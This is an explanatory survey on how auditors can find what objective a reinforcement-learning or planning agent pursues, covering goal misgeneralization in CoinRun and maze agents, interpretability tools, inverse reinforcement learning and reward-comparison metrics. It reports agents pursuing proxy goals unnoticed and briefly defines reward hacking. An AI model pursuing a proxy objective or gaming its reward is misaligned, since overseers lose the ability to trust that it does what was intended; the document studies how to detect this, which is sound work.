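# Locating goal representations inside reinforcement-learning and search-based planning agents

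## What planning agents are made of and what it means to find a goal in one

A planning agent is a computer program that chooses a course of action to achieve a result, such as escaping a maze or winning a game of chess. Some of these programs search explicitly through possible futures. Others are neural networks that learned to act by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning, and researchers have to find out whether they really look ahead. In either case, the finished agent may work towards a different result from the one its designers intended, and this can go unnoticed as long as the two results coincide.

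Someone who audits a chatbot can ask it what it is trying to do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying the insides of neural networks, also describes attempts to train one language model to put another model's internal states into words, but reports that such translators often rely on shortcuts. Neither approach helps with an agent whose only outputs are "up", "down", "left" and "right". An auditor has to infer that agent's objective from its behaviour or its parts. Behaviour alone is not enough, because two networks can respond identically to every test input and still compute their responses in different ways.

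### A mouse on nine squares

In a simple example, a mouse starts at the bottom left of a three-by-three grid, and a piece of cheese is at the top right. The state is the positions of the mouse and the cheese. The actions are moves up, down, left and right, and a move into the outer wall leaves the mouse where it was. The reward function assigns 1 to the move onto the cheese, which ends the episode, and 0 to any other move.

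What the mouse should maximise is the return, the sum of its rewards with later ones counting for less. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, write the expected return of a policy $\pi$ under a reward function $R$ as

$$V^R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right]$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and the discount $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the shortest route of four moves earns $0.9^3 = 0.729$, since counting starts at zero. A detour of six moves earns about 0.59. The discount is what makes hurrying worthwhile.

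A policy turns each state into probabilities over actions. A value function estimates the return still to come. For a mouse that always takes a shortest route, the value is 1 on a square next to the cheese, 0.9 two moves away and 0.729 at the start. Researchers write V for the value of a state and Q for the value of an action in a state. Bumping into the wall at the start has a Q of about 0.656 because it wastes one step.

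Reinforcement learning starts with a network that acts more or less at random. The network plays many episodes, and after each batch the training algorithm adjusts its weights so that actions that turned out better than expected become more likely. In the common actor-critic setup, a value function (the critic) predicts how well things will turn out, and the algorithm updates the policy (the actor) using the difference between the outcome and that prediction.

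Now suppose the cheese was in the top-right corner in every training episode. A reward function that gave a reward of 1 for reaching that corner would have produced the same rewards, so nothing in training distinguishes "get the cheese" from "go to the corner". Abdel Sadek and colleagues call the second a proxy goal. If the cheese is moved to the bottom-right square, the two goals involve reaching different squares, but the mouse's behavior may still not reveal which goal it has. A mouse heading for the corner has six shortest routes, one of which passes over the cheese, and anyone who saw it take only that route would wrongly conclude that its goal was the cheese.

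### Four ways to build a planner

The simplest design is a policy network without memory. At each step, it receives the current view of the board or map, computes its activations from scratch, and outputs move probabilities. If such a network represents a target, the representation is in its fixed weights or in the activations of the current step.

A recurrent network also carries a set of numbers forward from one step to the next. A plan can persist in this memory, and events from fifty moves ago can affect what the agent does now. An auditor therefore has to look at how the activations change over time as well as at single snapshots.

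In a third design, a network guides a tree search. The best-known example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go. The network's policy prior proposes promising moves, its value function scores the positions they lead to, and the search combines many of these scores to choose a move. The objective is spread across several parts, including the rule that defines a win, and the chosen move may differ from the one the policy prior ranked highest.

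In the oldest design, a programmer writes the objective by hand as a formula, such as travel time plus some weight times fuel, and a search procedure looks for the plan that scores best. An auditor can read the formula directly. Predicting its results in practice is harder because they also depend on the constraints, the planner's model of the world and how thoroughly it searches.

### CoinRun

The mouse is a simplified version of an experiment that became the field's standard example. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained memoryless agents on CoinRun, an arcade-style game with program-generated levels. The agent starts at the left, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and receives a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, beside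 a wall. The agents trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels, too many for memorising routes to work. After training, the researchers moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents ran and jumped as well as before, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues called this goal misgeneralization and distinguished it from the more familiar failure in which an agent stops doing anything sensible. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues show both failures in one agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. The agent got stuck when they flipped its view upside down. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed skilfully and accumulated negative reward. The reward function was correct throughout, unlike in reward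 hacking, which *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes as good performance on a proxy reward but poor performance on the true one.

CoinRun agents went for the coin far more often when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. A theorem by Abdel Sadek and colleagues helps explain why such a small share can matter. Training never finds the exact optimum; it stops within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of it. If the share of training levels that separate the two goals is no larger than $\varepsilon$, some policy that serves only the proxy falls within that tolerance. They propose letting an adversary choose the levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. In the ideal case this provably prevents the failure (up to the tolerance), but agents trained with the algorithms they tested still sometimes misgeneralized, so it is still necessary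 to inspect the finished agent.

How often the agent gets the moved coin is a poor guide to the goal it is pursuing. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and found that the agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, while a crude policy that only cycles through rightward moves and jumps got it in 55.50%. They suggest that the gap may come from avoiding monsters and pits, and they show one level in which the agent jumps against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. However, Langosco and colleagues, who used a different baseline, found that their agents missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy blind to it would, so a weak pull towards the coin cannot be ruled out.

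The same agent's critic and actor had also learned different proxies. Across 950 images, the critic gave high values to the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. Langosco and colleagues then built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but all 114 times the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept moving right. The critic had learned something like "reach the wall" and the actor "move right". Neither proxy involved coins, and examining only the critic or only the actor would have given a wrong account of the other.

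### What would count as finding the goal

The reward function shapes the agent's weights during training, but it is not part of the trained agent and can then be removed without changing the agent's moves. The objective is what the agent's choices tend to bring about when circumstances change. Shah and colleagues define it by behaviour alone, so a goal fits an agent if the agent's behaviour is consistent with doing that task well. They say this requires no internal representation of the goal, and they allow that several goals may fit at once.

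Locating a goal therefore requires more than describing the agent's behaviour. It means identifying particular activations, weights or lines of code that the pursuit depends on, so that changing them changes what the agent pursues. An agent could have a stable objective in the behavioural sense without having any such component. For example, the objective "move right" might be just a general bias in the network's output.

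It is easy to mistake a plan for an objective. If the cheese is in the top right corner of a maze, the plan "right, right, up, up" suits both a mouse that seeks cheese and a mouse that seeks the corner. Decoding an agent's next ten moves from its activations would be a considerable achievement, but it would not show what the moves are for. Determining that requires comparing the plans the agent makes in different layouts.

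A network may represent an object without pursuing it, and its goal may not be an object at all. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, while studying when a CoinRun agent should hand control to an expert. They trained two helper policies on the test levels to decide when to call the expert. The one that received the raw image called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one that received the agent's internal features called the expert 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent, mostly near ledges. They take this to suggest that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all.

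The evidence is indirect. Watching for ledges worked well in those levels, and the second helper may not have needed coin information even if it was present. Langosco and colleagues also traced which pixels most affected their critic's output and found that the coin was occasionally among them. But if Trinh and colleagues are right, an auditor who searched this network for a representation of the coin would correctly find none, and would learn very little about where the agent was heading.

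### What each tool can prove

A linear probe tests whether a network's activations contain a given piece of information. The researcher records the activations $h$ in many situations, labels each situation (cheese to the left, cheese to the right) and trains a simple classifier, $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$, to recover the label. Here $W$ and $b$ are learned numbers, and $g$ turns the result into a prediction. If the classifier works on new situations, the information can be read from the activations at that point in the network. Barez and colleagues stress that later layers may still ignore it. They also recommend training the same probe on random labels to see how much of the probe's accuracy comes from its capacity.

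Ablation removes the chosen activations, often by setting them to zero. If the mouse still finds its way around walls but no longer goes to the cheese, that is evidence that cheese-seeking depended on those activations. Unchanged behavior is less informative, because the network may hold the same information in several places. Ablation can also disrupt functions the researcher did not mean to affect.

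Activation patching is a more specific test. The researcher runs the agent on two mazes with the cheese in different places, and copies some activations from the second run into the first as the network computes its action. If the mouse in the first maze now heads for the cheese's location in the second, those activations encoded the location and the network used it. As a control, copying activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place should not change the mouse's behavior. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) applied this control to a real maze agent in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*.

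Researchers use steering vectors to control a network's behaviour. They subtract the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese, then add the difference to the running network, or subtract it, and watch the behaviour. Barez and colleagues warn that changing a behaviour is a much weaker result than identifying the mechanism behind it. With both steering and patching, it can also be unclear whether the edit changed the goal. A mouse that goes somewhere new may have acquired a new target, or it may still be seeking cheese while the edit has shifted where its network registers the cheese. Both count as retargeting, but the second changes the mouse's perception and leaves its objective the same.

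All four tools require the researcher to guess what to look for, which is a problem when the concern is an objective that nobody has thought of. A sparse autoencoder can supply candidates. It is a second network trained to reconstruct the activations as $h \approx Dz$, where $D$ is a large dictionary of directions and only a few entries of $z$ are nonzero for any one input. The researcher labels nothing in advance and examines what activates each entry after training. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a small success with an agent that had to learn from feedback which shape belonged in which bucket. Some entries matched concepts of the task, and others matched particular actions under a particular rule.

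Such a match is still a correlation. Barez and colleagues caution that many of the features these autoencoders extract may have no causal role, so a candidate still has to be tested with ablation or patching. Researchers have also used these tools mostly on transformers, the architecture of language models, whereas the CoinRun and maze agents are convolutional networks. Barez and colleagues list transfer beyond transformers among the field's open problems.

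## What an agent's behaviour alone can reveal about its objective

An auditor who cannot see inside an agent can still try to infer its objective from its behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning formalises this as the problem of finding a reward function for which the observed behaviour is optimal. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function and produces behaviour. Ng and Russell presented the first algorithms for the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000).

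The simplest case they considered is generous to the auditor. The agent acts optimally, and the auditor knows both the environment and the agent's action in every state. A candidate reward function passes if the agent could not do better under it by switching to a different action anywhere. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition for rewards that depend only on the state the agent arrives in. A policy $\pi$ is optimal for the reward function $R$ exactly when

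$$(P_\pi-P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R\;\ge\;0\quad\text{for every action }a.$$

Here $P_a$ is the matrix of probabilities of moving from one state to another under action $a$, and $P_\pi$ is the same matrix for the agent's own choices. The term $(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ is the value of each state for an agent that follows $\pi$. The inequality therefore compares the average value of the next state after the agent's own action with the average value after action $a$.

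Each of these inequalities is linear in $R$, so a computer can easily find reward functions that satisfy them. But far too many do, including $R=0$, which always works because every policy then earns the same reward. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and proposed choosing the reward function under which the observed policy beats its alternatives most clearly. This rules out $R=0$, but it only breaks ties and adds no evidence about the agent.

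### Rewards that behaviour cannot tell apart

Some of the ambiguity is only a matter of units. Amin and Singh prove that multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same constant to every state, leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged in every environment. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. But the constant has to apply everywhere and forever. If the mouse in the three-by-three grid got an extra 1 for each move only until the episode ended, it would avoid the cheese, because wandering forever would be worth $1/(1-0.9)=10$, while going straight to the cheese would be worth about 4.2.

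Potential-based shaping is a less obvious source of ambiguity. Designers often add small rewards along the way to speed up training, and Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when this leaves the best policy unchanged. Give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and replace the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ with

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

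In a chain of three states, A to B to C, the episode ends at C, the discount is 0.9, and the only reward is 1 for entering C. Potential-based shaping, with potentials of 0 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C, changes the reward for the step from A to B to $0+0.9\times0.5-0=0.45$ and the reward for the step from B to C to $1+0-0.5=0.5$. The return from A is $0.45+0.9\times0.5=0.9$, the same as before. If the agent can also wait in place, the best policy is still to keep moving. The shaped reward for waiting at B is $0.9\times0.5-0.5=-0.05$, and waiting there once before moving on lowers the return from B by 0.1 under both reward functions.

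Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged because the added terms cancel along any route. Each step adds the discounted potential of the state it reaches, and the next step subtracts it. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, and it depends only on the starting state, so the choice of route can't affect it. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the rewards, apart from positive linear rescaling, may alter the best policy unless more is known about the environment.

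An auditor who recovered the shaped rewards could easily mistake B for a goal in its own right, almost as attractive as C, although the agent behaves exactly like one that cares only about C.

Such ambiguities are harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in the auditor's intended use. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which reward functions remain possible after an observer has seen unlimited data of a given kind. "Partial identifiability" means that the data narrow the answer down only to a set of reward functions.

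A perfectly optimal agent's behaviour is compatible with a very large set of reward functions, including every one that makes the same actions best. An agent that makes random mistakes can reveal more. Suppose it chooses actions with probabilities proportional to $\exp(\beta A(s,a))$, where $A(s,a)$ is the action's value minus that of the best action, and $\beta$ is a known measure of the agent's reliability. How often it makes each mistake then shows how much worse that action is than the best one. According to Skalse and colleagues, the reward functions compatible with such an agent's behaviour can differ in only two ways. One is shaping, which could be ruled out if the observer could see the agent's Q-values as well as its actions.

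The other is what Skalse and colleagues call redistribution. Rewards can shift among an action's possible outcomes as long as their average stays the same. If an action leads to either of two squares with equal probability, a reward of 1 on each square and a reward of 2 on one and 0 on the other give the same average, so behaviour cannot distinguish them. The reward for an impossible move can be anything. None of this matters while the environment stays the same. But if a wall between two squares is removed, the old behaviour never constrained the reward for stepping through the gap. The recovered reward function may give that step any value, so predictions based on it are worthless there. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever an action has different effects in the new environment, one can pick any expected reward for it and find a reward function that gives that value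 and fits all the old data. This holds only if rewards can depend on where a move ends up, not just on the state and the action.

Shaping does no harm even then, because the added terms cancel in any layout as long as the discount stays the same. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that, for agents with a particular kind of built-in randomness, observing the same reward under two discounts or in sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity. A trained network's weights already reflect the discount, so in practice an auditor has to change the environment.

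### Goals and mistakes

All of these results assume that the observer knows how well the agent turns its goal into action. Without that assumption, the goal is much harder to identify. If a CoinRun agent has passed the coin and keeps jumping against the right-hand wall, it may be trying to reach the coin but be bad at turning round, or it may have been trying to reach the wall all along.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, the procedure, good or bad, that turns the reward function into a policy. The observer sees only the policy, $\pi=p(R)$. For any reward function, some planner produces the observed policy from it, so even knowing what the agent would do in every situation does not determine which reward function it has.

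Preferring the simplest pair of planner and reward can favour absurd pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann find this when they measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. For example, a mouse that always heads for the top-right corner has at least three absurd descriptions. One gives it no preferences and a planner that outputs those moves regardless. Another gives it a reward of 1 for each move it makes and a planner that grabs the largest immediate reward. A third gives it a penalty of 1 for each of those moves and a planner that always picks the worst option.

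The absurd pairs are close to the shortest possible descriptions of the policy. Running a pair's planner on its reward function produces the policy, so no pair can be much shorter than the policy itself, and the absurd pairs add only a few lines of code to it. A sensible pair also has to specify where the agent goes wrong and by how much, which probably makes it longer, though Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step and do not prove it. Simplicity also cannot settle whether the agent likes or dislikes something, because reversing the sign of the reward function and making the planner minimise instead of maximise gives the same behaviour at almost the same length.

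The argument has a technical weakness, acknowledged in the paper, because program length depends on the programming language. In a sufficiently contrived language, the sensible pair is the shortest. The result covers languages in which a few basic operations, such as negation and picking the largest number, are short to write.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that observers need what they call normative assumptions, which do not come from the observations. People often agree about what others want, so they presumably share some of these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann also point to an attempt to learn the planner from data, starting from a nearly rational agent and then adjusting to its systematic errors. They call it a promising first try, but near-rationality is itself a normative assumption.

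An auditor of a trained network has more evidence than someone guessing what a stranger wants, because the auditor may know the reward function and knows that training reinforced actions that did better than expected. This evidence makes it implausible that the agent hates the cheese and always does the opposite of what it wants. It does not help decide whether the agent's goal is the cheese or the corner, because training rewarded both equally. The theorem also covers only inference from the policy, so it does not apply to evidence from the agent's internals.

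### Scoring a candidate goal

A more modest approach is to start with a candidate goal and measure how well it predicts what the agent does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines such a measure, called maximum-entropy goal-directedness. It follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict it.

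The calculation starts with a utility function $U$, which gives each outcome a score. For every level of competence, it constructs the most random policy that achieves that level of expected utility. In the environments considered here, these policies have the form $\pi_\beta(a\mid s)\propto\exp(\beta Q_\beta(s,a))$, where $Q_\beta$ is a version of the Q-value that allows for the agent's randomness. A $\beta$ of zero gives random actions and a large positive $\beta$ gives nearly perfect ones. The score uses whichever $\beta$ predicts the agent best, and compares those predictions with chance:

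$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_\beta\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t\left(\ln\pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t)-\ln\frac{1}{|A|}\right)\right]$$

where $|A|$ is the number of available actions.

Suppose an agent has two actions, and the candidate goal gives one of them a probability of 0.9, compared with 0.5 by chance. If the agent takes that action, the gain over chance is $\ln0.9-\ln0.5\approx0.59$ nats (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms). If it takes the other action, the gain is $\ln0.1-\ln0.5\approx-1.61$ nats. An agent that takes the predicted action nine times out of ten therefore averages about 0.37 nats per decision. MacDermott and colleagues get 0.19 for a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The maximum with two actions is $\ln2\approx0.69$, for a mouse that always goes towards the cheese.

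A high score is evidence that the agent's success is not an accident, but it does not single out one goal. If the cheese was always in the corner, the goals "cheese" and "corner" predict the same behaviour and get the same score. A utility function and its negative also get the same score, because $\beta$ can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that one could give a negative score to agents that do worse than chance. This convention is sensible, but it is the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann said an observer would have to bring.

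The measure does deal with one of the absurd pairs. If the utility function may depend on the agent's own actions, any agent that never acts randomly can get the maximum score, because the goal "do what I do" predicts its actions perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting the auditor define utility over other things, such as the states the agent reaches.

The measure also does not reliably separate ends from means. If an agent can affect a target only through some intermediate step, it provably scores at least as high for the intermediate step as for the target. For example, if a mouse's moves affect its hunger only through whether it gets the cheese, the mouse will score at least as high for getting cheese as for being fed. To tell the two goals apart, an auditor would have to break the link, for instance by using cheese that does not feed the mouse.

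When an agent's goal is unknown, a program can search for the utility function with the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tried this on a small grid with a cliff, using policies that were optimal for a known reward function. When they made the task easier by widening the goal region from one square to four, the score for the true reward function fell, because many policies do well on an easy task and success is weaker evidence that a policy is pursuing the goal. The search still found utility functions with high scores. The policies always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal consisting of just those squares predicted their behaviour better, and scored higher, than the reward function they were optimal for.

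The score also applies only to the situations in which the auditor measured it. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one different choice at the start takes them to different parts of the environment. The auditor also cannot calculate the score from a log of past behaviour alone, because the calculation requires running other policies in the same environment.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. They find conceptual and technical problems in the definition by MacDermott and colleagues, and raise difficulties for methods that look for goals inside a model. An auditor can accept much of this and still test whether an agent goes to the coin or the wall when the two are apart, because that test does not require a general measure of how goal-directed the agent is.

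### What behaviour missed in a language-model agent

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared behavioural and representational evidence in one system. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid and told it to reach a goal square one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7×7 to 15×15 and from completely open to maze-like.

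The model made optimal moves 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids but only 78.7% of the time on the largest. It is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether the model pursued the goal less consistently on large grids or just found them harder. Reflecting or rotating the grids made no statistically significant difference, which counts against a simple bias towards one direction.

Arghal and colleagues then trained probes to reconstruct the map from the model's activations before it began its written reasoning. On 11×11 grids a linear probe identified 39.1% of the squares correctly, and a small neural network identified 75.7%. The reconstructed maps placed the agent and the goal less than two squares off on average, even on the largest grids, but were poor at locating walls.

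They next calculated the best moves on each reconstructed map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were right on the map decoded from the model, ranging from 37.4% in the most maze-like grids to 88.4% in fairly open ones. The decoded maps suggest that in many cases the model was pursuing the goal with a slightly wrong idea of where things were, whereas a count of bad moves would class all of these moves as failures to pursue it. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, looking inside the model provided evidence about the agent's mistakes that its policy did not contain.

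The strength of this evidence is uncertain. There are only four possible moves, and often two of them are optimal, so some of these matches would occur by chance. At every grid size, the true grid accounted for more of the model's moves overall than the single best decoded map did. The decoded maps accounted for more moves than the true grid when several possible positions for the agent and the goal were considered, but this also made it easier for a move to count as optimal. Most importantly, Arghal and colleagues could not show that the model used the particular activations they had decoded. Patching a single layer at those positions did not change the model's behaviour. Patching changed it only when applied to all layers at once, and only at the positions that held the grid or those just before the model's answer.

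They made one of their findings without probes. When they put a key in a grid that had no door, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key in 67.3% of runs. They suggest that the model had learned from games to associate keys with progress. This attraction would not have been visible in ordinary grids without keys.

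### Designing tests that separate rival goals

Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can change the layout freely needs only a small number of well-chosen environments to recover an agent's reward function, apart from its units, if the agent acts optimally in every environment it faces. If the experimenter has to choose from a fixed menu of environments, they show that a greedy strategy is close to the best possible. At each step, the experimenter observes the agent in whichever environment is most informative about the remaining candidate reward functions. A network that has learned a proxy may well not act optimally in a new environment, so the guarantee does not apply to it, but the strategy still makes sense.

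A better test than moving the cheese to the bottom-right square is to start the mouse in the centre and put the cheese at the bottom left. Moves down or left then lead towards the cheese, and moves up or right lead towards the top-right corner. Suppose a mouse with either goal moves towards its target 90% of the time. A move towards the cheese is then nine times as likely if the mouse's goal is the cheese as it is if the goal is the corner. Two such moves are 81 times as likely if the errors are independent.

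The auditor should also check that the agent can reach each target when no other target competes with it. A mouse that ignores cheese two moves away, but finds it when it starts somewhere else, probably has a different goal. If it never finds the cheese from any starting point, the test reveals little about its goal. Short, easy routes are best for this check because poor planning is unlikely to explain a failure on them. Changes that make the agent incompetent are useless for identifying its goal. For example, the sphere-visiting agent got stuck when Shah and colleagues flipped its view.

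There may also be more than two candidate objectives, as the passable end wall in CoinRun showed. Useless keys and similar decoys can reveal attractions that do not hurt the agent's performance in normal use. Arghal and colleagues made matched copies of their two-route grids without the key, so that they could attribute a difference in behaviour to the key.

Making an agent give up one reward for another shows how strongly it values the one it chooses. Suppose a crumb is one move from the mouse, the cheese is four moves away, and the episode ends when the mouse takes either. With a discount factor of 0.9, the cheese is worth 0.729 of its full value at the start. A competent mouse that takes the crumb therefore values it more than 0.729 times as much as the cheese. Moving the cheese closer until the mouse switches to it gives a more exact figure.

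These tests all need a list of objectives the agent might have. An automated search over utility functions can extend the list, but someone still has to decide which variables the utility may depend on. MacDermott and colleagues point out that an agent can get a misleadingly low score if it is strongly directed towards something nobody thought to measure.

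## Reading the objective from a value function

A Q-value combines the reward for an action with the discounted value of everything that follows. An auditor who can read an agent's Q-values, and who knows the discount and the rules of the environment, can subtract the second part to recover the first:

$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right]$$

The expectation averages over the states $s'$ that the action may lead to, and the value of a finished episode is zero. This formula is the Bellman equation rearranged to give the reward. Q-learning algorithms use the same equation to compute Q-values from rewards.

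In the earlier chain from A to B to C, the discount is 0.9 and entering C gives a reward of 1. Each state has one action, with $Q(A)=0.9$ and $Q(B)=1$. The inversion recovers the true rewards, giving $1-0=1$ for the step from B to C and $0.9-0.9\times1=0$ for the step from A to B. It also resolves the ambiguity from potential-based shaping, because the shaped rewards of 0.45 and 0.5 lead to the same moves but would make $Q(B)$ 0.5 instead of 1.

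The calculation also takes little compute. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) infers a probability distribution over Q-values from demonstrations and converts it into a distribution over rewards in one step. Computing Q-values from rewards would require running a learning algorithm.

But learned Q-values contain errors, which the inversion turns into rewards. If the network overestimates $Q(B)$ at 1.1, the recovered reward for the step from A to B is $0.9-0.9\times1.1=-0.09$, a penalty that isn't in the true reward. This error is harmless because the recovered rewards of −0.09 and 1.1 are a shaped version of the true ones, with a potential of −0.1 at B. The same is true of any error that is equal for every action in a state, but errors that differ between actions are not equivalent to shaping and can make the wrong action look best.

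In long tasks, the rewards recovered from a value function are small differences between large numbers. An agent that earns 0.01 per step forever, with a discount of 0.99, has a Q-value of 1, so a 1% error in that value is as large as the reward. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) handles noisy rewards by clipping extreme values and rescaling the rest. This stabilises training, but an auditor should look at the rewards before clipping, since the extreme values could reflect a strong and unexpected objective.

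### Every Q-function fits some reward

The formula recovers rewards from any set of Q-values, including those of a network with random weights. For example, if $Q(A)=5$ and $Q(B)=-2$, the recovered rewards are 6.8 and −2, and the correct Q-values for those rewards are 5 and −2. The inversion gives the reward function that would justify the Q-values, even if the agent pursues no goal.

*IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) proves a version of this for agents that choose actions with probabilities proportional to $\exp Q(s,a)$. For such agents, $\log\sum_{a'}\exp Q(s',a')$ replaces the maximum in the formula, and every Q-function then corresponds to exactly one reward function. Garg and colleagues used this result to fit a single Q-function to an expert's demonstrations and then recover the reward from it. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the recovered rewards had a correlation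 of 0.99 with the true ones.

That result is encouraging, but behaviour still does not determine the reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out that the part of the method that fits the expert's behaviour is unaffected by a family of changes that depend only on the state. A unique answer requires a further assumption, such as fixing the reward of one action in advance. An auditor who fits a Q-function to behaviour therefore faces the shaping ambiguity again, which reading the agent's own Q-values avoids. Garg and colleagues also acknowledge that their recovered rewards depend on the environment's dynamics, so the rewards cannot simply be reused in environments with different dynamics.

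The inversion also assumes that the agent's Q-values reflect how the environment really works. Suppose $Q(A)$ is 0.81 and $Q(B)$ is 1. The inversion again gives a penalty of 0.09 for leaving A. But an agent with no such penalty would have the same Q-values if it expected the step from A to end the episode without reward one time in ten. We cannot tell from the Q-values alone whether the agent has an unusual objective or a mistaken model of the world.

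Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, solve the same equation for the dynamics, given the reward functions. They trained a simulated two-joint arm to reach four positions, and recovered an almost exact model of its motion from rather inaccurate Q-values. In MountainCar, where a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, they trained one agent to reach certain positions and another to reach certain velocities. The two recovered models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. Agents with different goals can therefore contain nearly the same model of the world, and an auditor who recovered that model would not learn from it which goal an agent has.

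A better test of a recovered reward is whether it stays on the same feature when the layout changes. A reward that follows the cheese is evidence for cheese-seeking, while one that stays in the corner makes the corner the better candidate for the goal. A random network will probably give a different jumble of rewards in every layout.

### Comparing reward functions

To run this test, an auditor has to decide whether two reward functions are the same for practical purposes. Comparing them number by number would count shaping and rescaling as differences. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave et al., 2020) introduced a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that ignores both.

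EPIC first converts each reward function into a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\right]$$

The capital letters $S$, $A$ and $S'$ stand for states and actions drawn at random from fixed distributions. If a designer adds a potential to the rewards, the terms in the expectation cancel it. Suppose every move into C in the chain earns 1, from any state, and EPIC draws all three states with equal probability. The standard reward is then −1/3 for the step from A to B and 2/3 for the step from B to C. The shaped rewards of 0.45 and 0.5 give the same two standard rewards.

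EPIC then computes the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the two standard forms and defines the distance as $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. Since correlation doesn't depend on units, equivalent reward functions have a distance of 0 and exact opposites have a distance of 1. Gleave and colleagues prove that the distance bounds the return an agent can lose by optimising one reward function when the other is correct. In their experiments, it also predicted how well policies trained on a learned reward would do, even in new environments.

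The weakness appears in the chain, where the calculation needed a reward for an impossible jump from A directly to C. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that EPIC evaluates learned reward functions on transitions unlike those in their training data, where their outputs are unreliable. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses the related problem of samples that cover only a few of the possible transitions.

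*STARC* (2023) proves that no metric like EPIC is sound, so a small distance between two reward functions does not guarantee that an agent optimising one loses only a small share of the return at stake under the other. For example, two reward functions could assign the same enormous rewards to impossible moves but opposite rewards to possible ones. They would correlate almost perfectly but lead to opposite behaviour. A sound metric has to take the environment's dynamics into account.

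Knowing which reward functions are equivalent can also make a recovered one easier to read. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method by Jenner and Gleave that searches among equivalent reward functions for a simpler one, such as one with fewer nonzero rewards. Such a search could turn the rewards of −0.09 and 1.1 from the overestimated chain into 0 and 1 by adding a potential of 0.1 at B.

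None of these distances can distinguish the cheese from the corner as the goal on levels where the cheese is in the corner. The auditor still has to include levels where the cheese is elsewhere, and a network's Q-values are least reliable on those levels.

### What a critic leaves out

Many agents have no Q-values to invert. The CoinRun and maze agents learned with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an actor-critic algorithm whose critic usually estimates only $V(s)$. An auditor can use these estimates to calculate $V(s)-\gamma V(s')$ for the moves the agent makes, but the critic does not estimate a separate value for each action.

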